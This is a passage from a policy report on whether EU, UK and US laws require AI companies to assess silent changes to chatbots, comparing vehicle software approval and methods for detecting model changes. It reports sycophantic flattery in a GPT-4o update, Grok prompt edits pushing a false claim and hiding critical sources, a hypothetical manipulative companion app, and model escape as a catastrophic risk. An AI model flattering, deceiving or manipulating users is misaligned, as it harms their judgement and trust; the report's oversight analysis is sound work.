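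It is unclear how far the duties reach beyond search. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it often answers without searching the web. The designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, a precedent that points towards a narrow reading. But Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ordinary chat as a system related to search, which would bring it into the assessment.

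The boundary between search and chat may matter less than it seems for changes in manner. If the same model writes the answers in both, retraining it to be more agreeable would presumably affect search answers too. A change confined to a companion voice or a roleplay mode would be easier for OpenAI to leave out of its risk assessment.

Designation also gives vetted outside researchers the right to request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against those risks are adequate. They might, for example, ask for test results from before and after an update, which outsiders now see only if OpenAI publishes them.

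### Whether a change in manner would count

Suppose OpenAI retrains ChatGPT to be warmer once the duties apply. Whether it has to assess the change before release depends first on the word "functionalities". In ordinary use, a functionality is something a service lets people do, such as send messages or edit photographs, and a warmer chatbot lets them do nothing new. Article 34 uses the broader phrase "design or functioning" for the risks a company must assess each year, so lawmakers had that phrase available when they chose "functionalities" for the duty before deployment. On this reading, OpenAI can leave the change until its next annual assessment, by which time people may have been using the warmer chatbot for months.

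The argument for a wider reading is based on the purpose of the duty. A company can alter risk more by replacing the model behind an old feature than by adding a minor new one, and the narrow reading would let it do so without any prior assessment. Article 34 also expressly lists algorithmic systems as a source of risk. A chatbot's persona, unlike its colour scheme, affects what the model tells people about their quarrels, their health and their plans.

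Even on the wider reading, the EU rule requires an assessment only if the company thinks a critical impact is likely. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it could have concluded in good faith that no assessment was necessary. The FDA's standard of "could" depends less on the company's forecast than the EU's standard of "likely". Running a fixed sycophancy test on every update, and using the result to decide whether a full assessment is required, would reduce that dependence further.

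System prompt edits are harder to classify, because some fix a typing error and others change what the product does. Companies make them so often that treating each one as a new functionality would be absurd. However, an edit that lifted a ban on sexual roleplay would let users do something they could not do before, even though it changed only a line of text. It would be more sensible to classify edits by what they permit than by which layer of the system they change. By that test, xAI's instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims is a borderline case, because Grok could already discuss politics, but the edit made some kinds of reply more likely on a platform where everyone could read them.

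New defaults raise a different difficulty because the feature already exists. If OpenAI made a previously optional companion persona the default for every user, the persona would reach most of them for the first time, since most people keep the defaults they are given. That is a reason to treat the change as a deployment, though OpenAI could argue that it had deployed nothing. Lowering the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code, would be much less likely to qualify. It can spoil someone's work, but it is only weakly connected to any of the listed risks.

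The EU's wording covers withdrawals least well because it refers to deploying functionalities. Removing GPT-4o did not deploy one, unless one counts the model that replaced it, but the removal itself distressed people. Ofcom's guidance covers withdrawals better because it lists removing functions as well as adding them.

Under the British rules, a retrained persona on a service as large as ChatGPT looks much more like a significant change, because Ofcom gives a new model inside a recommender as an example. But Ofcom says the duty is meant to cover changes that could affect the risk of harm from *illegal* content. A model that became more willing to encourage suicide would raise that risk, but a model that told people they were right in every quarrel would not, nor would the loss of an AI companion. A law that covered the harms in the Replika and GPT-4o cases would need something like the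 British trigger combined with the European list of risks.

### From the design of a feed to mental health

The EU's list of risks is useful only if the Commission is willing to link a product's design to its users' state of mind. It did so on 6 November 2026, when it announced preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* outlines the reasoning. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, so someone who lingers on videos about sadness, isolation or body image can get an endless stream of them. The Commission considers that such "rabbit holes" can damage mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults.

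Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that videos can cause harm through repetition even if each one complies with TikTok's rules. TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeated exposure to permitted videos could affect well-being. It rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium, and supported that rating with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those figures don't measure how often people still see a series of permitted videos on the same sad theme.

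A sycophantic chatbot could do harm in a similar way. A single reply that takes the user's side breaks no rule and may be right, but hundreds of them might leave the user unable to see anyone else's point of view. A company that assessed this risk by counting banned replies would repeat TikTok's mistake. It would have to test whether the model ever disagrees with the user during long conversations, and perhaps across several conversations with the same simulated user.

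The comparison has limits. The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can still contest them, and they concern how an established feed works, not a particular update. There is also little evidence of accumulation for chatbots. But the Commission's published summary describes what the design can do to vulnerable people and gives no measurements of harm. If a potential for harm is enough to require a diligent assessment of a feed, it should be enough for a chatbot with a known tendency to flatter, although it would not prove that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

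### Self-assessment, vague thresholds and slow enforcement

Critics mainly complain that companies assess themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Advancing Platform Accountability* judged that the first published round of EU reports fell far short of what the law made possible. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which looked at risks to elections and public debate, found no substantive progress in the reports of November 2025. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* summarises a study casting doubt on whether the reports, in their present form, can provide meaningful transparency or accountability. In Britain, some of the assessments Ofcom reviewed in the first year raised "serious concerns", according to Wiggin's *Risk Assessments*, and companies had to submit new versions.

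Self-assessment is still useful because it commits a company to a written position that others can check. Isola could show the mismatch between TikTok's evidence and its rating only because TikTok had published both. The Commission can also hold X's silence about Grok against it. The company also knows its product better than a regulator does, at least at the start. These arguments are strongest when outsiders read the reports promptly. EU companies must send theirs to the Commission as soon as they are complete, but the public sees them only after an audit, as DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* explains. In Britain, only certain categories of service must send Ofcom their assessments without being asked. This year Ofcom formally demanded them from more than 70 of the largest and riskiest sites.

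The vagueness of "critical" and "significant" also has an advantage. A precise list of features written in 2022 would probably have omitted chatbots, whereas the Commission was able to bring ChatGPT under the existing Act. But a company with a strong reason to release something will tend to decide that it falls below the threshold. Ofcom's worked examples reduce that freedom while keeping the law flexible. The Commission could publish similar examples for AI models, including whether replacing a chatbot's default model always meets the threshold.

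The regulators' slowness is harder to excuse. More than ten months after opening their cases on Grok, neither had reached a final decision. When MPs questioned Ofcom's leaders on 20 October, its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, acknowledged a perception that it was slow or legalistic. He said in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Ofcom had first had to write the codes it could judge companies against. He added that its cases were "highly disputed" and that it had not known what Grok did with such images until it investigated.

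Regulators can also change a company's behaviour before they reach a decision. TikTok suspended its rewards within a week of the Commission's first request, and X announced restrictions on Grok ten days after Ofcom made contact. Even those responses would be too slow for an update like GPT-4o's, which lasted less than a week. The duty can help with such short-lived changes only if fear of a later fine makes the company test them before release.

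The launches of TikTok Lite and Grok's image editing were also highly visible, so the Commission knew which report to demand. If a company silently changes a persona, the regulator may never learn that there was anything to assess. A duty to assess changes therefore needs a dated log that the regulator can inspect, covering even the changes the company judged too minor to assess. FDA inspectors can similarly ask for a device maker's records.

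### British plans for chatbots

Many chatbots fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that the Act applies if users can share a chatbot's output with one another or create chatbots for others to use, or if the chatbot searches more than one website or database. Separate rules require age checks on services that can generate pornography. A companion app that does none of these things has no duty under the Act to assess anything, even if its users become strongly attached to it.

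The Act can apply to a chatbot without covering everything it generates. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's standalone app, although it was investigating Grok on X. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. The same distinction applies to text, so if ChatGPT encouraged a child's eating disorder in a private conversation, the duties on content harmful to children would cover the reply only if it came from a web search.

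The minister responsible for technology told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. Ofcom said two months later that it was supporting this work. In October 2026 Cheshire, speaking about online safety in general, told MPs that Ofcom might ask the government for more powers where it reached the limits of the Act.

Extending the existing duties to private conversations would close the gap that protected the standalone Grok app. It would also require companion apps to assess significant changes before making them. But these assessments would cover only the risk of illegal content and, where children are likely to use the app, of content harmful to children. Luka could have done such an assessment before it removed erotic roleplay from Replika and correctly concluded that the change would reduce both risks.

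## Laws and proposals on modified AI models

The platform laws apply to a chatbot mainly when it searches the web or publishes on a social network. Laws written for AI apply to the model or system itself, and each has its own test for when a change means the company must meet its duties again. Lawmakers wrote these tests for other dangers, such as unfair hiring software or help with biological weapons, so a company can often change a chatbot's manner without triggering any of them.

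### High-risk systems in the EU

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, some regulated products themselves, and systems intended for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

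A "substantial modification" reopens that assessment. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines it as a change after release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter its intended purpose. *Article 43* then requires the provider to put the modified system through a new conformity assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text, is slightly broader because it refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, which is close to the FDA's test of what a change could do.

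If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described and assessed at the start do not count as substantial and need no new assessment. This gives providers a reason to describe the first version broadly, and CERRE calls the breadth of that description a strategic choice.

In one of CERRE's invented examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide promotions and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer one, or if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights. That depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such changes. Facchini's startup experiment with two Gemini models suggests that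 replacing the model can make a large difference to this kind of software.

A planned change to one system can also cause trouble in another that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's program to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm program is more sensitive for patients whom the first program rates as high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its program under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarms may become less reliable, although neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

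Most ordinary chatbots are outside this part of the Act because their providers do not intend them for a listed purpose. They also have no first conformity assessment that a regulator could compare the new version with. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it does not change the model. CERRE considers the case less clear when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs.

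The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list the layers where changes occur, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". This wording would not cover a prompt that makes a chatbot more flattering, because such a prompt adds no new capability. CERRE also proposes assessing whether a change significantly affects a system's behaviour, including its bias and robustness. That test would be better suited to changes in how a chatbot talks to users.

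These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. The exemption for older systems spares companies from reassessing them all at once, but it gives companies a reason to leave an old design alone, or to describe a significant change as a minor one.

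### General-purpose models and the one-third test

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

According to the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run. Anything the same provider does to the model afterwards is part of that lifecycle and does not create a new model. On this reading, GPT-4o remained one model through OpenAI's five major updates, and a similar series of updates today would not restart the provider's duties.

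The provider must still keep its documentation up to date. If the model presents "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. The Commission expects more thorough work at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". A company could reasonably argue that a routine personality update is not a key decision.

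It is also uncertain whether sycophancy counts as a systemic risk. The definition covers harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, which could include widespread damage to people's judgement. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and sycophancy also occurs in weaker ones.

Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Abraham and Bucknall describe it as covering documentation, monitoring and reports on updates. They complain that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a company must disclose a change or re-evaluate the model.

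The guidelines' one numerical test for modifications applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. That party normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

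This threshold is far above what it takes to change a model's manner. Computing power is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data, so whether retraining a given model reaches the threshold depends mostly on how much data is used compared with the original training. Suppose the original provider trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and another company retrains it to be warmer on 3,667 rewritten replies averaging 500 tokens each. The retraining would use about 1.8 million tokens, while the threshold would be 5 trillion, about 2.7 million times as many. Ibrahim and colleagues used the same number of replies in their experiment, and this was enough to make the models less accurate.

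Abraham and Bucknall criticise the compute threshold because it does not cover many changes made after release, such as new system prompts and filters. The threshold also does not apply to the original provider, yet most of the best-known changes to chatbots are ones that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic made to their own models.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the AI Act applies regardless of computing power or a system's listed purpose. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. It also bans subliminal techniques. The article could in principle apply to a new persona, whichever layer of the system the company changed.

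The conditions are demanding. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers its severity, scale and duration, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the people affected are.

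The ban can apply even if the company intends no harm. However, Freshfields reports that the Commission accepts that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that this depends on whether the company took appropriate steps to prevent and limit the manipulation. The ban therefore gives companies an indirect reason to assess changes, because having tested an update for flattery could help them defend themselves.

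The ban would apply very differently to the report's main kinds of persona change. If a companion app released an update that made its characters invent emergencies whenever a user tried to cancel a subscription, that would be a deceptive technique, and the main dispute would be over how much harm it did. The case for applying the ban to the GPT-4o update of April 2025 is much weaker, because OpenAI seems to have produced the flattery by accident and withdrew it within days, and nobody measured how many people made harmful decisions because of it. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay would almost certainly be outside the ban, since users were harmed by losing a companion, not by being manipulated into a decision.

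Greater warmth alone would not be enough either. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include companion systems designed to increase engagement without manipulation or deception. The experiments on expressive voices are broadly consistent with this, although they lasted only a month.

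### Live tests before release

It is also unclear when the AI Act's duties begin for a version still being tested. The Act exempts research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE points out that companies routinely give randomly chosen users of a product already on sale answers from an updated version. Companies also put unreleased models on public comparison sites and offer private previews to selected customers.

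For high-risk systems, the Act provides a regulated way to run live tests. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. If regulators treated every live test as a market release, companies would face the full set of duties each time they wanted feedback. But exempting all live tests would let a company expose many people to a new persona by classifying the release as research. Limiting the number of users and the length of the test would be a sensible compromise, especially if the company had to run its offline checks first.

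### Substantially modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). According to National Law Review, developers with annual revenues above $500 million have further duties, and California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year.

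Unlike the EU's one-third test, this trigger applies to the company that built the model. A major retraining of a chatbot's underlying model might well qualify. But the law mainly covers catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's examples include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model escaping its developer's control. Harm spread across many separate conversations, such as slightly worse marriage advice given to a million people, would not count as a single incident, even if the total harm were large.

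New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same trigger. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. The report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and types of output. Developers may publish it on the day they deploy the model, so users might get the report and the new model together.

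Both laws leave room for argument about what "substantially modified" means. In New York, large developers must publish a framework that includes when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Each developer writes its own threshold, but outsiders can at least hold it to what it has published. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that a new office in New York's financial regulator can adopt rules to implement the Act. That office might be able to set a firmer standard.

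A group of state attorneys general addressed the effects on users more directly in December 2025, when they wrote to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs and asked for tests. The letter created no new legal duty, but it concerned behaviour that OpenAI's release tests had failed to measure eight months earlier.

### The May 2025 Grok edit under each rule

The prompt edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations is a useful test of these triggers because it was deliberate and silent, and it plainly changed what users read. Some of the rules were not yet in force, so the table shows how they would have applied if they had been.

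| Rule | What triggers it | Would the edit have triggered it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | No. Grok was a general chatbot with no listed purpose |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Another company's modification, using over a third of the original computing power | No. The prompt was xAI's own, and editing it took no training |
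| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No particular change; the duty is continuous | Possibly, if the edit created a risk specific to advanced models |
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Probably not, because harm would be hard to show |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Very unlikely. The model's weights stayed the same |

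Tests based on computing power miss the edit because they measure how much computation went into a change, and a few lines of text can alter every answer without any training. Tests based on catastrophic risk miss it because they apply to models that could contribute to one enormous accident, whereas the edit showed many people a false political claim, with a small and uncertain effect on each.

The ban on manipulation fits the edit better in principle, since whoever wrote the instruction wanted Grok to present a false claim as real. But the replies were so out of place that users noticed within hours, so it is hard to argue that they distorted many decisions. The February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was closer to the banned conduct, because most readers had no sign that anything was missing. A regulator would still have to show that the missing sources led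 people to make decisions likely to cause significant harm.

A rule aimed at a particular effect on users can also miss the edit. Grok was not flattering users, so it could have passed a test for sycophancy. The Chinese rules of July 2026 forbid AI services from inducing emotional dependence, which was not Grok's problem either. The platform laws come closer to covering the edit because Grok published its replies on X, but under the EU's law someone would still have to argue that a prompt edit deploys a new "functionality".

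The edit would most clearly trigger a rule that applies to the component itself, such as Abraham and Bucknall's proposal that companies log every change to a system prompt. A log would not show whether the edit was harmful, and someone willing to bypass xAI's review might have bypassed the log too. But a company could tell that the rule applied without predicting a catastrophe or estimating anything.

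### Why lawmakers chose narrow triggers

Lawmakers and regulators had defensible reasons for these choices. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that technology companies had fiercely opposed. He said it overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and deliberately "light-touch", relying mainly on transparency and setting no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

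Legislators narrowed SB 53 further. A California Assembly committee document lists changes such as simpler disclosures, lighter duties for developers earning less than $500 million, and a rule that some kinds of safety incident count only if they involve actual harm. A duty to assess every change in a chatbot's tone would have had little chance of passing as part of that bill.

The European Commission's reasons were more technical. It wanted conditions that were "simple to check", because many small companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Computing power is a single number that developers can usually estimate, though the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The high threshold also protects companies that adapt other people's models. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission says that most fine-tuning and minor modifications should not give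 these companies a provider's duties.

This is a good argument for exempting a small firm that fine-tunes an open model for its own customers. It is much weaker for a company that changes a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people, because that company can afford to test the change and already has both versions. A simple rule could also be based on the number of users instead of computing power. Users are easy to count, as the EU's 45-million threshold for platforms shows, and their number is a better guide to how many people a change in manner could affect.

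The authorities expect to revisit some of these choices. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet its one-third test and that its approach may change as the technology develops. Lawmakers acknowledge in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day need further legislation. But their concern was catastrophic risk, so extending the law this way would cover more models without covering more of the effects that a change in a model's manner has on users.

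## Matching the assessed version to the running one: vehicles and AI services

If a company changes a product after assessing it, or runs a slightly different version from the one it tested, the results may no longer apply, and outsiders may be unable to tell. AI laws are vague about which changes make a company's duties apply again, but even a precise law would be hard to enforce if nobody could establish which version people were using. Carmakers already face this problem because they now change a car's steering and braking software long after an authority has approved it.

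### How vehicle rules track software

In Europe and many other places, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle against technical rules, such as those on braking and steering, before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation No. 156 (UN, 2021) deals with what happens to that approval when the software changes. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive updates.

The maker must first have a software update management system, a set of procedures for testing, recording and delivering updates. An authority audits these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check on the maker at any time and withdraw the certificate. It also tests a vehicle to confirm that the maker does what its documents describe. VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the British approval authority, says this differs greatly from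 conventional vehicle rules because the auditors interview people and look at how the maker manages risk.

An identification number called the RXSWIN links the approval to the software. The X stands for the number of a technical regulation. Steering comes under Regulation 79, so in an example from the certification company UL, the number begins with "RX79", followed by the maker's code for one version of the steering software. The maker keeps a register of all the software each number covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered the files. This data can include a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. An inspector can read the number, or the software versions themselves, through the car's standard diagnostic port and compare them with the register.

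The number changes only if new software requires an extended or new approval. A smaller fix does not change it, but the maker must still record the fix's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the fix passed its tests. Under amendments adopted by the UN's vehicle forum in November 2025, a maker that updates vehicles already on the road needs a number for every approval it assesses, unless it plans no updates for that system. This reading comes from a working paper summarised in *UN R156* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules.

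To decide whether an update affects an approval, the maker asks whether the update changes any of the values the authority relied on, whether it adds or enables functions the vehicle did not have when approved, and whether the original test results still cover the vehicle. The maker also has to consider any other system the vehicle needs to run safely.

An update to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which can take over the driving in motorway traffic, affected the system's approval. In December 2024 Germany's vehicle authority approved a version that raised the maximum speed from 60 to 95 km/h, and Mercedes offered it to existing owners as a software update. The maximum speed is part of the approval, so Mercedes could not treat the change as a routine improvement. If a car carries an RXSWIN for automated driving, an update like this has to change it, so an inspector can tell which of two outwardly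 identical cars has the faster version.

The maker must also be able to tell the vehicle's user about a wireless update before installing it. The notice covers the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take, what will not work in the meantime and any instructions. Afterwards the user must be able to learn whether the update succeeded and what it changed. One notice can cover a group of similar updates. Read literally, these rules do not guarantee that the owner is told anything, because the regulation's definition of "vehicle user" includes authorised technicians and even the maker's own employees.

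### A version number for a chatbot

A chatbot could have a similar number that identifies one combination of weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and default settings. The automatic check that might have caught Grok's retired instructions in July 2025 would need a register listing each number and the combination it identifies.

Carmakers have two advantages over chatbot companies. An approved car comes with a list of values, such as a maximum speed, so its maker can check whether an update changes any of them. A general chatbot has no such list unless the law creates one, for example by limiting sycophancy as in the draft plan for GPT-4o. The car's software is also in the car, where an inspector can plug in a reader. A chatbot runs on its company's servers, so users see only the version number the company chooses to send them, and someone with access to the servers would have to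 verify it.

A single version number on the settings page would be wrong for many users because of A/B tests, staged rollouts and routing. Each reply would have to come with a version number, so that someone who got a disturbing answer could report exactly which version produced it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Germany reported a case in 2026 where assessment and enforcement ran into problems because one authority had certified a vehicle maker's update procedures and another had approved the vehicle itself. A regulator of chatbots could avoid this by having the same body audit a company's procedures and inspect its register.

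### Security fixes under the Cyber Resilience Act

Urgent fixes complicate any such system because a company may bundle them with changes that need more thought. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a cybersecurity law for hardware and software products, makers will have to supply security updates separately from changes in function where this is technically feasible, so that people can stay protected without accepting new features, according to a guide from Sorena. Most of the Act's duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

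The Act also has its own test of "substantial modification". If a change meets it, the law treats the product as newly placed on the market, according to the law firm Linklaters. Under the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, a software update usually does not count if it does not change the product's intended purpose and introduces no new security risks. But an update can count even if it is meant to improve security, Addleshaw Goddard reports. The EU (2024) states in the Act's recitals that it makes no difference to the test whether a new feature arrives by itself or with a security fix.

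The Act's test concerns cybersecurity, so it would not apply to a chatbot that only became colder. Its separation of fixes from other changes would still be a good rule to borrow. A company could release an urgent filter at once, but could not include a new personality in the same update and call it all a safety fix. The rule would be easy to follow for filters and prompts, but harder for retraining, since one round of training can make a model safer and change its manner at the same time.

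### What AI companies disclose

Chatbot companies fall far short of the vehicle system. The Silent Updates Scorecard (Abraham and Bucknall, August 2026) rates nine companies that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts that run other companies' models. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety evaluations, with four more for hosts. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

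| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or versioned names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 of 9 |
| States which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| States which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders match a response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

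The companies publish a lot about safety, but it is hard to tell which running model the results describe. OpenAI's GPT-5 report, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but does not specify whether OpenAI tested the snapshot dated 7 August 2025 that developers can request. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so an evaluation that gave only that name could refer to any of them.

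Anthropic is the partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

A model's behaviour can also depend on its host. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on each. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available. This suggests that companies could identify versions much more precisely than they do. However, a hash covers only the files used to calculate it, and customers still have to trust that the host is running those files.

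The zero in the last row of the table reflects a strict test. A company that sends a dated model name with every response still fails, because the customer can't verify that the name is accurate. The result therefore shows only that outsiders can't confirm that a company serves the model it evaluated. It doesn't show that any company serves a different one.

One person did the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the companies independently. There is at least one error. The number of companies, out of nine, that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions is four in the text but three in the code beside it. The difference would move the average by only about 0.1 points, but this question bears most directly on silent changes. On either count, most of the companies do not document such changes. Outsiders' limited access to Meta's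 API during the study may also have contributed to its low score.

The total score is a poor guide to how well a company treats its chatbot users. Most of the questions are about the API, such as whether developers can make a model's answers repeatable. The scorecard also leaves out the content of system prompts, on the grounds that outsiders cannot inspect them. Anthropic therefore gets no credit for publishing its chatbot's prompts, although users may learn more from them about why Claude has changed than from a dated model name.

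### How outsiders detect changes

Outsiders who don't want to rely on a company's documents can test the running service. But this testing can be legally risky, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

The simplest method is to ask the same questions regularly and compare the answers, as Vasilyev did with political questions. This can measure the behaviour people care about, but distinguishing a real change from ordinary variation takes many questions. One project that ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

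Another method compares the wording of many answers instead of marking them right or wrong. The tester collects answers to the same prompts in two periods and counts the positions at which each pair of answers differs. If answers from different periods differ more than answers from the same period do, the model has probably changed.

The cheapest method uses the log probabilities that some APIs return for the model's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). These numbers reveal small shifts that may not yet have altered any answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", ask for a single token in return, and repeat this several times in each of the two periods they are comparing. They average each candidate token's log probability within each period, then take the difference between the periods. The test score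 is the mean absolute difference across tokens.

Suppose one token averages −0.10 before and −0.12 after, and another averages −2.50 before and −2.90 after. The differences are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score, which is their average, is 0.21. To check whether noise could explain that score, the tester mixes the samples from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the random groups differ by at least 0.21. If they rarely do, the model has probably changed.

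Chauvin and colleagues compared the three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the tester compares | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Correct answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
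| Output distributions | Wording of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Word probabilities | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

They then checked 189 live API endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download, so customers might expect them to stay the same. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they followed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so most of the 37 remain unconfirmed. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities.

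*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first words. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the word with the highest score, but when two words are nearly tied, tiny variations in the computation decide between them, so both appear when the prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. To find such prompts, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. Each later check sends five of the kept prompts three times each and compares the results with 50 earlier answers to each prompt.

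On a similar set of altered models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.90, with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

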